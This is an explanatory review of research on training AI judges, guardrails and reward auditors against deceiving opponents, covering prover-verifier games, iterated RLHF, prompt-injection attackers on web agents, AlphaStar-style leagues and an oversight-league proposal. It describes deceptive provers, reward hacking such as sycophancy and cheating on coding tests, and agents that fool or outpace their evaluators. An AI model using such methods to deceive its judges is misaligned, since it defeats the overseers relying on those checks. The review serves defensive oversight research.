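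The system answered 56.9% of 1,024 test problems correctly, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a prover trained in the ordinary game. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover might have done better if it had been able to reason before writing its proof.

Like the judge in the ordinary game, their judge restarts every round and trains on stored solutions from all the rounds so far, but each round has twice the weight of the one before. After five rounds, the newest would make up 52% of the mixture and the oldest 3%, instead of 20% each with equal weights. Doubling the weights makes old opponents fade at a constant rate. When Heinrich and Silver faded old strategies this way in their poker simulation, exploitability levelled off, so a long run might hit a similar limit.

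Separating the solver from the translators could also make a translator's role less useful for predicting whether its answer is correct. The solver is wrong on about 43% of test problems, and the faithful translator's output then supports a wrong answer. A judge that accepted everything from the faithful translator and rejected everything from the sneaky one would be right only about 78% of the time. In the ordinary game, this shortcut works better as the helpful prover becomes more accurate.

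Kim and Lee report that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing arguments in the second round than in the first, which they take as a sign that the judge had become more robust. But they show only two rounds. By the second, the judge had trained on just two sources, the untrained translators and those from round one, and they did not test it against new attackers. The experiment shows that the procedure runs with smaller, openly available models, but it provides little evidence on whether training against past deceivers helps.

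### Would the latest deceiver have been enough?

Kirchner and colleagues do not report a run in which the judge trained on the latest prover alone, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from including past provers rather than from adversarial training in general. For a judge one thousandth of the prover's size, they also chose each round's share of the training mixture according to whether robustness increased from round to round, so the increase at that size is partly a result of their selection. They then used the same shares for the other sizes, so the strong result at one hundredth of the prover's size is better evidence.

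One would expect training against only the latest prover to work badly in this setup, because the judge restarts each round and so has never seen the earlier provers' tricks. The prover restarts too, so it could find the same easy exploit again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran something close to the missing comparison and found a smaller effect than this argument suggests. Their judges scored how good a response was, not whether it was true. The graded models had no instruction to deceive, but reinforcement learning still pushed them towards responses that the judge scored too highly. A much larger reward model supplied the true scores in place of human raters.

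Each experiment ran for four rounds. In every round, Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons between the latest model's responses to 1,000 instructions, retrained the judge from its starting weights and then trained the graded model against it. They compared three ways of choosing the judge's data:

- only the comparisons from the latest round;
- a sample from all the rounds, of the same total size;
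- all the comparisons from every round.

Training the judge on a sample from all the rounds worked only slightly better than training it on the same amount of data from the latest round. Training on all the data from every round worked best, but by the fourth round this judge had four times as much data as the others, and more data reduces this kind of exploitation even when the opponent doesn't change. Retraining the judge in any of the three ways made a large difference. Heavy optimization against the first judge drove the true scores below zero, while the scores stayed positive with all three retrained judges.

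These models also restarted each round, so forgetting should have hurt the judge that saw only the latest data. Perhaps models with no instruction to deceive made much the same mistakes every time, so the latest examples covered the older ones too. The evidence for that judge is also thinner, since it comes from four training runs, while most of the other results come from eight. The models were also small, with 410 million parameters for the graded model and 70 million or 160 million for the judges.

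Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping the old judges instead of the old data. With smaller judges, averaging all past judges' scores gave no significant gain over using the latest judge alone. With larger judges, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest one worked nearly as well by the fourth round as keeping all the data. Keeping old judges may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a growing dataset, but only if each judge is good enough.

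### A guardrail trained against a weighted pool

A guardrail is a model that approves or rejects the actions another AI model wants to take. It judges whether an action is authorized rather than whether an answer is true, but it also faces an opponent, which tries to get harmful actions approved. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared a pool of past attackers with the latest attacker.

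The guardrail and attacker keep fixed weights, but each has a written library of lessons that a language model revises after every round. Each training example puts a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same simulated environment, so the guardrail can't tell them apart by topic or tools, which are some of the simplest cues.

Man and colleagues chose opponents using a version of policy-space response oracles, which samples saved attackers according to their equilibrium weights and gives each one a small extra chance of selection. For comparison, they trained one guardrail against only the latest attacker and another against an attacker that never updated its lessons.

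They tested the results on 474 scenarios with a held-out attacker, a different language model. The first column of the table gives the share of harmful goals the attacker achieved, and the other two give the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.

| Guardrail | Harmful goals achieved | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
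| Untrained, with a fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Untrained, with explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Trained against a never-updated attacker | 35.8% | 64.2% | 74.0% |
| Trained against the latest attacker only | 36.2% | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| Trained against the weighted pool | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Training against the pool lowered attack success by 5.1 percentage points, or about 24 of the 474 scenarios, compared with training against the latest attacker alone. Training against the latest attacker was no safer than training against one that was never updated, so in this experiment updating the attacker reduced attack success only in combination with the pool. The order was slightly different on a second benchmark, where the attacks were fixed in advance. Attackers there succeeded 1.1% of the time against the guardrail trained against the pool, 1.7% against the one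 trained against only the latest attacker and 2.1% against the one trained against the never-updated attacker.

An untrained guardrail that always gave the same refusal message was about as safe as the one trained against the pool. But the agent left many more legitimate tasks unfinished, because the message didn't explain what was wrong with a rejected action. When an untrained guardrail explained its refusals, attack success rose by 9 points. Training against the pool removed most of that increase, and the agent completed about 10 points more of its legitimate tasks under attack than with the fixed message.

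Each of these guardrails comes from a single training run, so the 5-point gap could partly reflect chance differences between runs. Even if training always gave the same result, the gap would have a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of scenarios, treating the two tests as independent.

The pool was also very small. Man and colleagues ran four rounds of updates on each side but deployed the guardrail from the second round, which had the best results on the training examples. By then the attacker had been updated only twice, so the pool held at most three versions of it, including the starting one. They also tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail and put the results in a table called a cross-play matrix. No attacker was the strongest against all the guardrails, which is a reason to keep older attackers. But many differences in the matrix were tiny, and with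 65 training pairs, one pair changed the result by about 1.5 points.

### Web agents and past attackers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, ran a similar comparison with web agents, which carry out tasks in a browser. Their agent is not a judge, but it has to decide which text on a page to trust, because an attacker may have planted misleading instructions there. Both the agent and the attacker update their weights, unlike the guardrail. In each training episode, the agent faces an attacker drawn with equal probability from all the attacker checkpoints so far. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of repeating tricks that work only on outdated versions. *CoER* (2026), a later defence for agents, instead trains both sides against current and past opponents.

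Wang and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs. The strongest attacker succeeded 34% of the time against the agent trained on past checkpoints and 41% of the time against one trained only on the latest attacker. Averaged over several attackers, the rates were 12% and 15%.

The comparison against the strongest attacker favours the pool-trained agent, because that attacker came from the same training process. The pool-trained agent had trained against the attacker's earlier checkpoints, while the other agent had never faced the attacker. Some of the 7-point gap may therefore reflect familiarity with one line of attackers.

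AgentDojo is a better test because its tasks and attacks differ from those in training. Attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against the pool-trained agent, 6.6% against the agent trained on only the latest attacker, and 6.3% against the untrained model. Training against only the latest attacker therefore did not make the agent safer and may have made it slightly less safe. Wang and colleagues conclude that a population of attackers is critical to robustness. But SPAG, an earlier adversarial method that also trains against only the latest attacker, reached 5.4% as well, so switching to SPAG helped as much against unfamiliar attacks as adding a pool did.

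## How does AlphaStar's league work, and what did each kind of agent add?

A pool of past checkpoints contains only opponents that earlier training produced, so training against it will not reveal a weakness in the learner that none of them attacked. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight for about ten minutes. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents for this game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues therefore built a league, which adds exploiters to the pool (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). An exploiter only has to find a weakness in another agent, not beat every opponent.

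The experiments below used video games, card games and a drone simulation. None involved a judge, so the results are only indirect evidence about judges.

### Three kinds of agent

StarCraft II has three playable races, each with its own units. For each race, the league trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, 12 agents in all. Every agent started as a network trained to imitate human games. As the agents learned, the league added frozen copies of them to the pool, which held almost 900 players after 44 days.

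| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Beat everyone | Find weaknesses in the current main agents | Find strategies that nobody in the pool can beat |
| Opponents | Current main agents and the whole pool | Main agents, mostly the current ones | The whole pool |
| When the league freezes a copy | At regular intervals | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or at a time limit | After it beats every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or at a time limit |
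| Reset | Never | After every frozen copy | With 25% probability after each frozen copy |

A main agent plays 35% of its games against current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. It plays the other 15% against past main exploiters and old main-agent checkpoints that it used to beat but no longer can. If there are no such opponents, it plays those games against current main agents.

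A new main exploiter may lose almost every game, which gives it little to learn from. While it wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it plays half the time against their older checkpoints, choosing those close to its own level.

A reset returns an exploiter to the network that imitates humans. Its frozen copy stays in the pool, so the main agents can keep learning to defend the weakness it found. Vinyals and colleagues use resets to encourage diversity, because an exploiter that starts again may find a different weakness rather than just refine its attack on the old one. The exploiters' strategies can be fragile, because only the main agents have to be robust. Zhang and colleagues point out that training these extra agents significantly increases the computation.

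### Choosing opponents by difficulty

Uniform sampling wastes many games on old players that the learner beats almost every time. PFSP instead draws opponent B from a set of candidates with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where x_B is the learner's probability of beating B and the sum runs over all the candidates. Vinyals and colleagues use two weighting functions:

- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger p concentrates more of the games on them.
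- f_var(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength.

The default rule is f_hard. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f_var, because an agent can learn as little from playing much stronger opponents as from playing much weaker ones. The table shows how each rule would divide games among four opponents with invented win rates.

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Uniform | f_hard, p = 1 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
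|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The choice of how to sample opponents matters more in a large pool. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against 899 players but only 10% against one exploiter. Uniform sampling would give that exploiter about 0.1% of the games, so the agent could keep losing to it and still have a high average win rate. With f_hard, the exploiter gets 2% of the games if p is 1 and 26% if p is 2. This shifts the aim from a high average win rate towards a high win rate against the hardest opponent, which is closer to low exploitability.

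### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in a smaller setting, with one map, one match-up (both players using the Protoss race) and a limit of 10 billion training steps. They began with main agents alone, then added each kind of exploiter.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
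| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

Elo is a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. In AlphaStar's ratings, a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" opponent scores 603. Adding main exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating by 153 points, and adding league exploiters raised it by another 131, so each kind seems to have found weaknesses that the other missed.

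The choice of test opponents may have favoured the full league. Of the 57 opponents, 20 were early league exploiters from a full league run. A main agent that had trained with league exploiters had more practice against opponents of that type.

Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. It is one league's expected score against the other when each uses the mixture of its players that is hardest to exploit. Suppose one league's players can only play rock or paper, and the other's can play all three moves. With a draw counting as half a win, the first league scores 33%, because the second can mix paper and scissors against it. Adding a hundred more players that choose rock would not change the score, but adding one that chooses scissors would raise it to 50%.

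A league therefore scores higher on this measure when it includes agents that play strategies the others lack. But exploiters can raise the score just by being available for the mixture, even if the main agent doesn't improve, so the Elo gains are more relevant to a developer who will deploy a single model. The percentages also depend on the population that a league faces, so the ranking is more informative than the exact values.

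Human games also added variety. The main agents sometimes earned extra reward for following strategies from human games, and all agents paid a penalty for straying too far from the network that imitated humans. In a comparison that used only main agents, removing all human data cut the rating from 1540 to 149. An exploiter has to find a strategy before the main agent can learn from it, and in StarCraft II it would rarely find a good one without human examples.

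### What past opponents added

In a separate comparison, also without exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues varied how the main agents chose their opponents. They measured forgetting by the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest agents only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
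| All past players equally (fictitious self-play) | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players, weighted by PFSP | 1273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent, but it forgot how to beat some earlier opponents. On average, at least one of its past versions beat it more than half the time. Sampling past players uniformly largely prevented this but lowered the rating by 376 points. PFSP recovered 130 of those points and protected against forgetting about as well. The even mixture of self-play and PFSP was as strong as self-play and forgot as little as the agents trained only on past players.

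Like a test of a judge on its deceiver's old checkpoints, the second measure doesn't cover strategies that no past version used.

Later experiments also support training against the latest opponent to build strength. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), which studies a card game, agents trained against current opponents did better than those trained against past checkpoints. With one learning algorithm, the win rates in the hardest test were 43.5% and 40.6%, respectively. The paper's explanation is that old checkpoints give broader practice but less pressure to improve.

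*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated drones to chase or evade each other, with the same amount of experience for each method. Self-play gave the best average result in both roles. Pursuers trained with PFSP kept the evader in view more often than pursuers trained with uniform sampling. For evaders, which of those two methods worked better depended on the pursuer they faced. Small differences are weak evidence because each method had only two training runs.

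Prioritizing opponents may not help if the opponents don't beat one another in a loop. *IRumAI* (2026) tested PFSP in the card game rummy with opponents that formed a strict ladder from weak to strong. In a single run, PFSP did 3.4 percentage points better than uniform sampling against one opponent and 3.7 worse against another. A judge might gain just as little from PFSP if its deceivers formed a similar ladder.

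### Was AlphaStar hard to exploit?

Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents from the full league against 17 held-out validation agents. Each validation agent had trained without exploiters to follow one hand-picked strategy, such as the cannon rush, an early attack that builds cannons near the opponent's base. The main agents did better against these opponents as training went on. In the graph's caption, Vinyals and colleagues describe the reverse, a growing share of validation agents that beat the main agents, but they also call the trend a sign of robustness, so the wording is probably a slip. The main agents had also practised strategies from human games, so the validation agents' strategies were not entirely new to them.

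Two other results suggest that the main agents were not just cycling through the same strategies. At each point in training, the mixture of players that was hardest to exploit consisted mostly of recent ones. Vinyals and colleagues also counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors loops in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents improved fairly steadily, while the exploiters supplied the strategies that beat one another in loops.

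On the game's public server, AlphaStar earned a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. But it played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues caution that these games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". A judge that supplies rewards normally faces repeated play, since the same model can try thousands of answers and learn from every score.

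*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) pointed to published games in which strong players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies, including the cannon rush. The cannon rush was also one of the held-out validation strategies, so a rising validation score did not guarantee that AlphaStar was safe even against the strategies it was tested on.

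In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured exploitability more directly. They trained agents for the fighting game *Street Fighter II* with several methods, including a league with both kinds of exploiter, then froze the best agents and trained a new opponent against each. Agents could play on the left or right of the screen, so the table gives two figures for each measure.

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo | Games won by a new exploiter |
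|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn against each other's latest version | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's agents had much higher ratings, but a new exploiter still beat them in 94% of games. Human players also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments. The league used about 14 times as many training steps as the simplest method but was barely harder to exploit.

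PFSP shows a similar gap between strength and exploitability in *Footsies*, a simple fighting game. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) found that PFSP agents beat agents trained with every other method it tested. But new opponents trained against the finished agents did not do significantly worse against PFSP than against two versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The real differences could be larger, because McDonald and colleagues tuned each method only lightly and a new opponent may miss the best exploit. Even so, a judge that beats more deceivers than other judges do may be just as easy for a new deceiver to fool.

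### Exploiters with assigned strategies

In the original league, the main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. But when Huang and colleagues rebuilt the league, they found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses, perhaps because searching freely for a winning strategy gets harder as the main agent improves. An exploiter may therefore fail because it is weak, even if the main agent can still be exploited.

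Their solution was to give most exploiters a particular strategy to follow, taken from a set of 193 build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) from human games. After each reset, an exploiter became one of three types:

- 30% of the time, it started from the current main agent and refined one of the main agent's most successful strategies. This type looks for weaknesses in the details of play.
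- 50% of the time, it started from the network that imitates humans and learned a strategy that the main agent rarely carried out properly. This type looks for weaknesses in overall strategy.
- 20% of the time, it searched freely, as in AlphaStar.

An exploiter kept its assigned strategy until the next reset, so it could train on that strategy alone. Teaching it an unfamiliar strategy required a more careful reward. AlphaStar's reward measured how similar the actual build order was to the target, and exploiters learned to build the common units while skipping the critical ones. Huang and colleagues instead rewarded each correct item up to the first mistake, then trained the exploiter towards the item it should have built. In six unfamiliar build orders, exploiters trained this way built the final item 50% to 80% of the time once everything before it was in place, while those with the old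 reward never built it.

Huang and colleagues also trained agents to predict the opponent's strategy from what they could see, and rewarded them for scouting. After five days of training, the researchers played the main agents from five versions of the league against one another and recorded each version's lowest win rate.

| Version of the league | Worst win rate of the main agent |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar's exploiters | 6% |
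| Exploiters with randomly assigned strategies | 12% |
| Exploiters with strategies chosen as above | 21% |
| AlphaStar's exploiters, plus opponent prediction and scouting | 19% |
| Chosen strategies, plus opponent prediction and scouting | 50% |

Assigning strategies to the exploiters helped, and choosing those strategies based on the main agent's record helped more. Better information about the opponent helped about as much as better exploiters, and combining the two worked far better than either alone. This fits the earlier point that varied opponents can't help a judge that lacks the evidence to tell true from false.

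After ten days, the full method's main agent won at least 44% of its games against every player from both leagues, while the rebuilt AlphaStar's worst result was 1%. The 44% is fairly strong because half of the comparison involved a league the agent had never trained with. But the full method combined the new exploiters with better information, so this result doesn't show how much the exploiters contributed.

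Huang and colleagues also ran the test of repeated play that AlphaStar lacked. Three professional players each played 20 games against an agent trained for 50 days, with breaks to study recordings and plan new strategies. The agent won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that no player found a strategy that beat it continually, but its opponents were still learning how to beat it when the test ended. The agent won an opening best-of-five match against every player, so it must have lost more games than it won after that against the two who finished level.

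### Opponents from outside the league

All the exploiters described so far came from the same training process as the agents they attacked. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) tested the effect of more play against fixed opponents from outside that process. It trained two sets of agents to play the card game *Exploding Kittens* with the same pool of opponents. The pool contained the agents' own past checkpoints, agents trained by other algorithms, a hand-written program and a random player. The only difference was that, for one set, 40% of the opponent choices excluded the agents' own checkpoints.

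Two language models that neither set of agents had trained against won 14.8% of their games against agents trained without the rule and 7.3% against agents trained with it. But the rule seemed to hurt against other trained agents. In a tournament of 20, agents trained with it had an average rank of 17.7, compared with 14 for those trained without it. Ananda Kumar trained each recipe only once with each of two learning algorithms, so chance could explain some of the difference. The pattern is plausible, though, because fixed opponents shift practice time from the strongest and most familiar rivals to a wider range of play.

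*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trained a poker agent against a small league of its highest-rated checkpoints, a separate buffer of its other past checkpoints and a set of deliberately weak hand-written players. The league had no exploiters. The agent also had a memory of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, it won about 1.1 big blinds per hand against the weak players it had trained with and slightly more against new ones. An agent trained on the league alone, without this memory, won about 0.5 per hand against the weak players the first agent had trained with.

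Murgoci and colleagues did not add the three sources one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what each contributed. But when they hid the earlier hands from the finished agent, its winnings also fell to about 0.5 big blinds per hand. Training against the wider mixture therefore helped the agent little unless it could also recognize which kind of opponent it was facing.

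## How can a league be built around a judge?

In AlphaStar's league, main agents had to play well against every opponent, while exploiters only had to find weaknesses. A league for oversight would train the judge as a main agent and deceivers as exploiters.

- The judge is the main agent. It trains on answers from the newest deceivers and from saved copies of earlier ones.
- Some deceivers act as main exploiters. Each trains against the current judge until the judge regularly accepts its false answers. The league then saves a copy and resets the deceiver, as AlphaStar's league did with its main exploiters.
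- Other deceivers act as league exploiters. They train against all the saved judges and look for falsehoods that every one of them accepts. A main exploiter may find only a flaw that the last update introduced, but a falsehood that fools every past judge points to a blind spot that no update has fixed.

A judge league differs from AlphaStar's league in two ways. Two StarCraft II agents can play each other, but a judge can't play a judge, so the league needs one pool of deceivers and another of judges. Each StarCraft II game also ends with a winner, but in a judge league somebody has to know which answers are false to determine who won.

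### Honest arguers

A judge that faces only deceivers can win by rejecting everything. It would make no mistakes on 1,000 false answers, and no exploiter could beat it. If the league adds 1,000 true answers, the same judge is right only half the time. The league therefore needs honest arguers, models that earn reward when the judge accepts their true answers. Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover has this role. Kim and Lee assign their translator the faithful or the sneaky role with equal probability, and prove that a leader-follower equilibrium of their game requires a judge that is both complete and sound.

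In *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the judge reviews software changes for security flaws. The attackers write both flawed changes and clean ones of similar size, so recognizing who wrote a change doesn't help the judge. An attacker also earns reward when the judge wrongly flags a clean change. These attackers therefore look for correct work that seems suspicious, whereas a helpful prover moves towards correct answers that are easy to accept. A judge league would probably benefit from both, because a judge that sees only easy correct answers may learn to reject difficult ones.

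Researchers should measure both how often a judge misses errors and how often it rejects correct work, because training can improve one and worsen the other. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic to judge single steps in mathematical solutions, against a generator that turned correct steps into wrong ones. On one set of human-labelled steps, the first round of training raised the share of wrong steps the critic caught from 74% to 86%, but lowered the share of correct steps it accepted from 68% to 59%. After a second round, it caught 77% of wrong steps and accepted 75% of correct ones. On another benchmark the first round had the opposite effect, so training against a deceiver does not always make a judge more suspicious.

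### How sharply should the league favour difficult deceivers?

Suppose three past deceivers fool the current judge 5%, 20% and 60% of the time. The league could draw on them equally often, in proportion to those rates, or in proportion to the squared rates. The last two options correspond to AlphaStar's rule for favouring difficult opponents, with its exponent set to 1 and 2 respectively.

| | Fools the judge | Equal shares | Proportional to the rate | Proportional to the squared rate |
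|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver A | 5% | 33% | 6% | 1% |
| Deceiver B | 20% | 33% | 24% | 10% |
| Deceiver C | 60% | 33% | 71% | 89% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 false answers | | 283 | 474 | 557 |

Sharper weighting gives the judge more mistakes to learn from, but most of the gain comes from the first step. Squaring the rates adds only 83 mistakes per 1,000 answers.

Squaring also gives the judge a reason to specialize again. If the three deceivers wrote in the three styles of the earlier deception game, a policy that screened for C's style would reject at least 90% of the false answers under squared weights. Checking the reasoning rejects 80%, so the judge would do better to learn C's style. Under proportional weights, the screening policy would reject 74% or 82%, depending on which style B used.

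The league can correct this by measuring the rates again. Once the judge catches C as reliably as A, squared weights would move 89% of the training to B. But the judge would then be training mostly against one deceiver at a time, much as it would if it faced only the latest opponent.

A deceiver can also drop out of training by accident. With squared weights, A supplies about six of every 1,000 false answers. The judge has a 74% chance of rejecting all six, which would put A's measured success rate at zero. If the league set its weights from that measurement, A would get no further training time, and nobody would notice if the judge later lost the ability to catch A's tricks. Splitting a tenth of the training equally among the three deceivers would prevent this, and would give A, B and C 4%, 12% and 84% of the total. More measurement also helps. *CoER*, the defence for tool-using agents,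 keeps each new checkpoint in a trial slot until it has completed at least 224 evaluations, spread over seven sets of tasks.

A third danger is that C may be difficult because its answers carry wrong labels or because the judge lacks the evidence to check them. A league that favours difficult opponents would then spend most of its training on examples that teach the judge nothing or mislead it. AlphaStar's alternative rule, which favours evenly matched opponents, is only a partial safeguard. It would give the three deceivers 11%, 36% and 54% of the training, so C would still get the largest share.

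Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, have some evidence that training a judge on too many responses from one attacker can worsen results. They added a trained attacker's responses to a reward model's training data. About 1,000 examples worked best, and adding more made the final results worse. They suspect that the attacker's responses were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfitted to them.

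Opponents that are too easy can also do harm. After the first round, Chen and colleagues' new generator fooled the new critic only 13% of the time. When they trained a critic on those contests together with the first round's data, its accuracy on a benchmark of human-labelled steps fell from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then paired the new generator with the older critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training on that data raised accuracy to 77.7%. This supports weighting opponents by difficulty to some extent, though it is a single comparison with one generator.

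### The oversight league proposal

In 2022 Paul Bricman proposed a scheme of this kind, called an oversight league. Its two players are an agent that does useful work and an evaluator that scores it. Each trains against the current version of the other and against a mixture of past versions, which Bricman compares to AlphaStar's main exploiters and league exploiters. The agent does the exploiting, rather than a separate deceiver, so the model that developers want to use also gets practice at fooling evaluators.

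Bricman wants the evaluator to stay slightly ahead, and gives it several kinds of training that the agent does not get:

- Simulated future opponents. Developers would run both players forward through several updates in an isolated setting, then adjust the present evaluator to avoid changes that the agent could quickly counter.
- Adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations chosen to cause the largest possible error.
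- "Contrastive dreaming". Developers would alter an input heavily until the evaluator gave it the best possible score, then train the evaluator to reject the result.

Developers could also let only the evaluator inspect the agent's internal workings. The proposal is untested, and Bricman lists five assumptions it depends on.

1. Nobody will write down human values exactly before very powerful AI arrives, so developers will have to rely on an imperfect evaluator.
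2. A sufficiently capable agent can fool any fixed evaluator, and an agent that improves faster than its evaluator will eventually fool it.
3. Human evaluators cannot improve fast enough to keep up.
4. An evaluator can be slightly ahead of the agent and still leave it enough successes to learn from.
5. Even a small lead for the agent is catastrophic, because it could use the lead to make its advantage permanent.

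Chen and colleagues' results bear on the fourth assumption. A generator that won 13% of its contests produced training data that harmed the critic, while one that won about a third produced useful data. The range of useful win rates may therefore be narrow, and a league might have to match opponents deliberately to stay within it.

The fifth assumption has not held in the training experiments so far. Kirchner and colleagues could let the sneaky prover overtake the judge and then retrain the judge, because they had the correct answers and the prover could only write solutions. If an agent that can act in the world overtook its judge, its developers might not get the chance to retrain the judge.

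One objection readers raised to the proposal matters for any judge league. Many evaluators would fit the same starting examples of good behaviour, and nothing ensures that training settles on the one people want. Bricman replied that the agent would supply an unlimited stream of increasingly subtle bad examples, which would keep ruling out wrong evaluators. As partial support, Bricman pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a model trained to spot its fakes. These networks produce nearly realistic images without anyone defining realism, but the images still have visible flaws. Bricman was not sure that pressure from the agent would make the evaluator match human preferences accurately.

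The reply also assumes that the agent's outputs are bad. As the agent improves, some of them will be good, and an evaluator that learns to reject them all will move away from what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that a model that generates all its own reward signals often fails to develop a reliable evaluator and still needs preference data from people.

The other objection concerned the second assumption, that evaluators can be ranked from weak to strong. A reader imagined an agent that can fool a very strong evaluator, and a very weak evaluator that only checks whether it is facing that agent. The agent can't fool the weak evaluator, although almost any other agent can. Bricman agreed that the assumption was probably the most fragile of the five, and wondered whether the proposed training could ever produce an evaluator like the weak one.

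The imagined evaluator is an extreme case of specialization, since it resists one deceiver by recognizing it and has no ability to judge truth. Ordinary co-training can produce a judge very close to this. Kirchner and colleagues' judge could have learned the same shortcut in the early rounds, when the two provers were easy to tell apart. A judge's success against a strong deceiver is therefore poor evidence that it will resist weaker ones.

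### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, built a system with several of these parts. A language model called the Hacker looks for responses that a frozen reward model scores too highly. A small classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. If R is the reward model's score, the Hacker's reward is

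R + λ ln A,

minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting model. The weight λ is 0.5 in the main experiments. A response that the Auditor is certain about keeps its full score, and one with an A of 0.1 loses about 1.15 points.

The Auditor's genuine examples are responses that people preferred. Its bad examples come from the Hacker, which raises the problem that Bricman's reply left open, because some high-scoring Hacker responses are simply good. Beigi and colleagues filter them with the score

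S = (1 − C) × G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred response, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures how closely the Hacker's response and the preferred response match in the direction they differ from the rejected one inside the reward model. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 6, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, S is only 0.15, and the Hacker's response is probably better. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2, and the high score probably comes from something other than quality.

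Beigi and colleagues also keep a store of up to 1,000 past Hacker responses that the Auditor failed to catch, and sample more often from those it finds most convincing. This is closer to AlphaStar's prioritized sampling, applied to single responses instead of opponents, than to fictitious play, which is what they call it. When the store is full, they remove the responses that the Auditor now catches easily, so the Auditor stops practising on those tricks and could forget them. Cutting the store to 250 responses raised the rate of cheating on coding tasks from 18.4% to 25.0%, while doubling it to 2,000 made almost no difference. They did not report a run without the store, so the benefit of using past responses at all is unknown.

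Two other features keep the contest balanced. After an initial period, the Auditor updates only while the Hacker is fooling it, which gives the Hacker time to catch up. The Hacker trains against a slowly moving average of the Auditor's weights, so it cannot adapt to every small change.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and use it to train an ordinary model. They multiply each score by A squared or A cubed. With A squared, a response that scores 10 keeps 8.1 points if A is 0.9 but only 0.4 if A is 0.2. The table gives the results for one 8-billion-parameter model on three kinds of exploitation: sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length and cheating on coding tests.

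| Training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The last two rows both use the Hacker's responses, so the gap between them comes from the separate Auditor. The reward model's activations may hold information that its single score leaves out. In a set of 1,000 high-scoring responses, the reward model gave the 500 genuine ones an average of 0.91 and the 500 exploitative ones an average of 0.89. The Auditor's averages for the same groups were 0.89 and 0.21.

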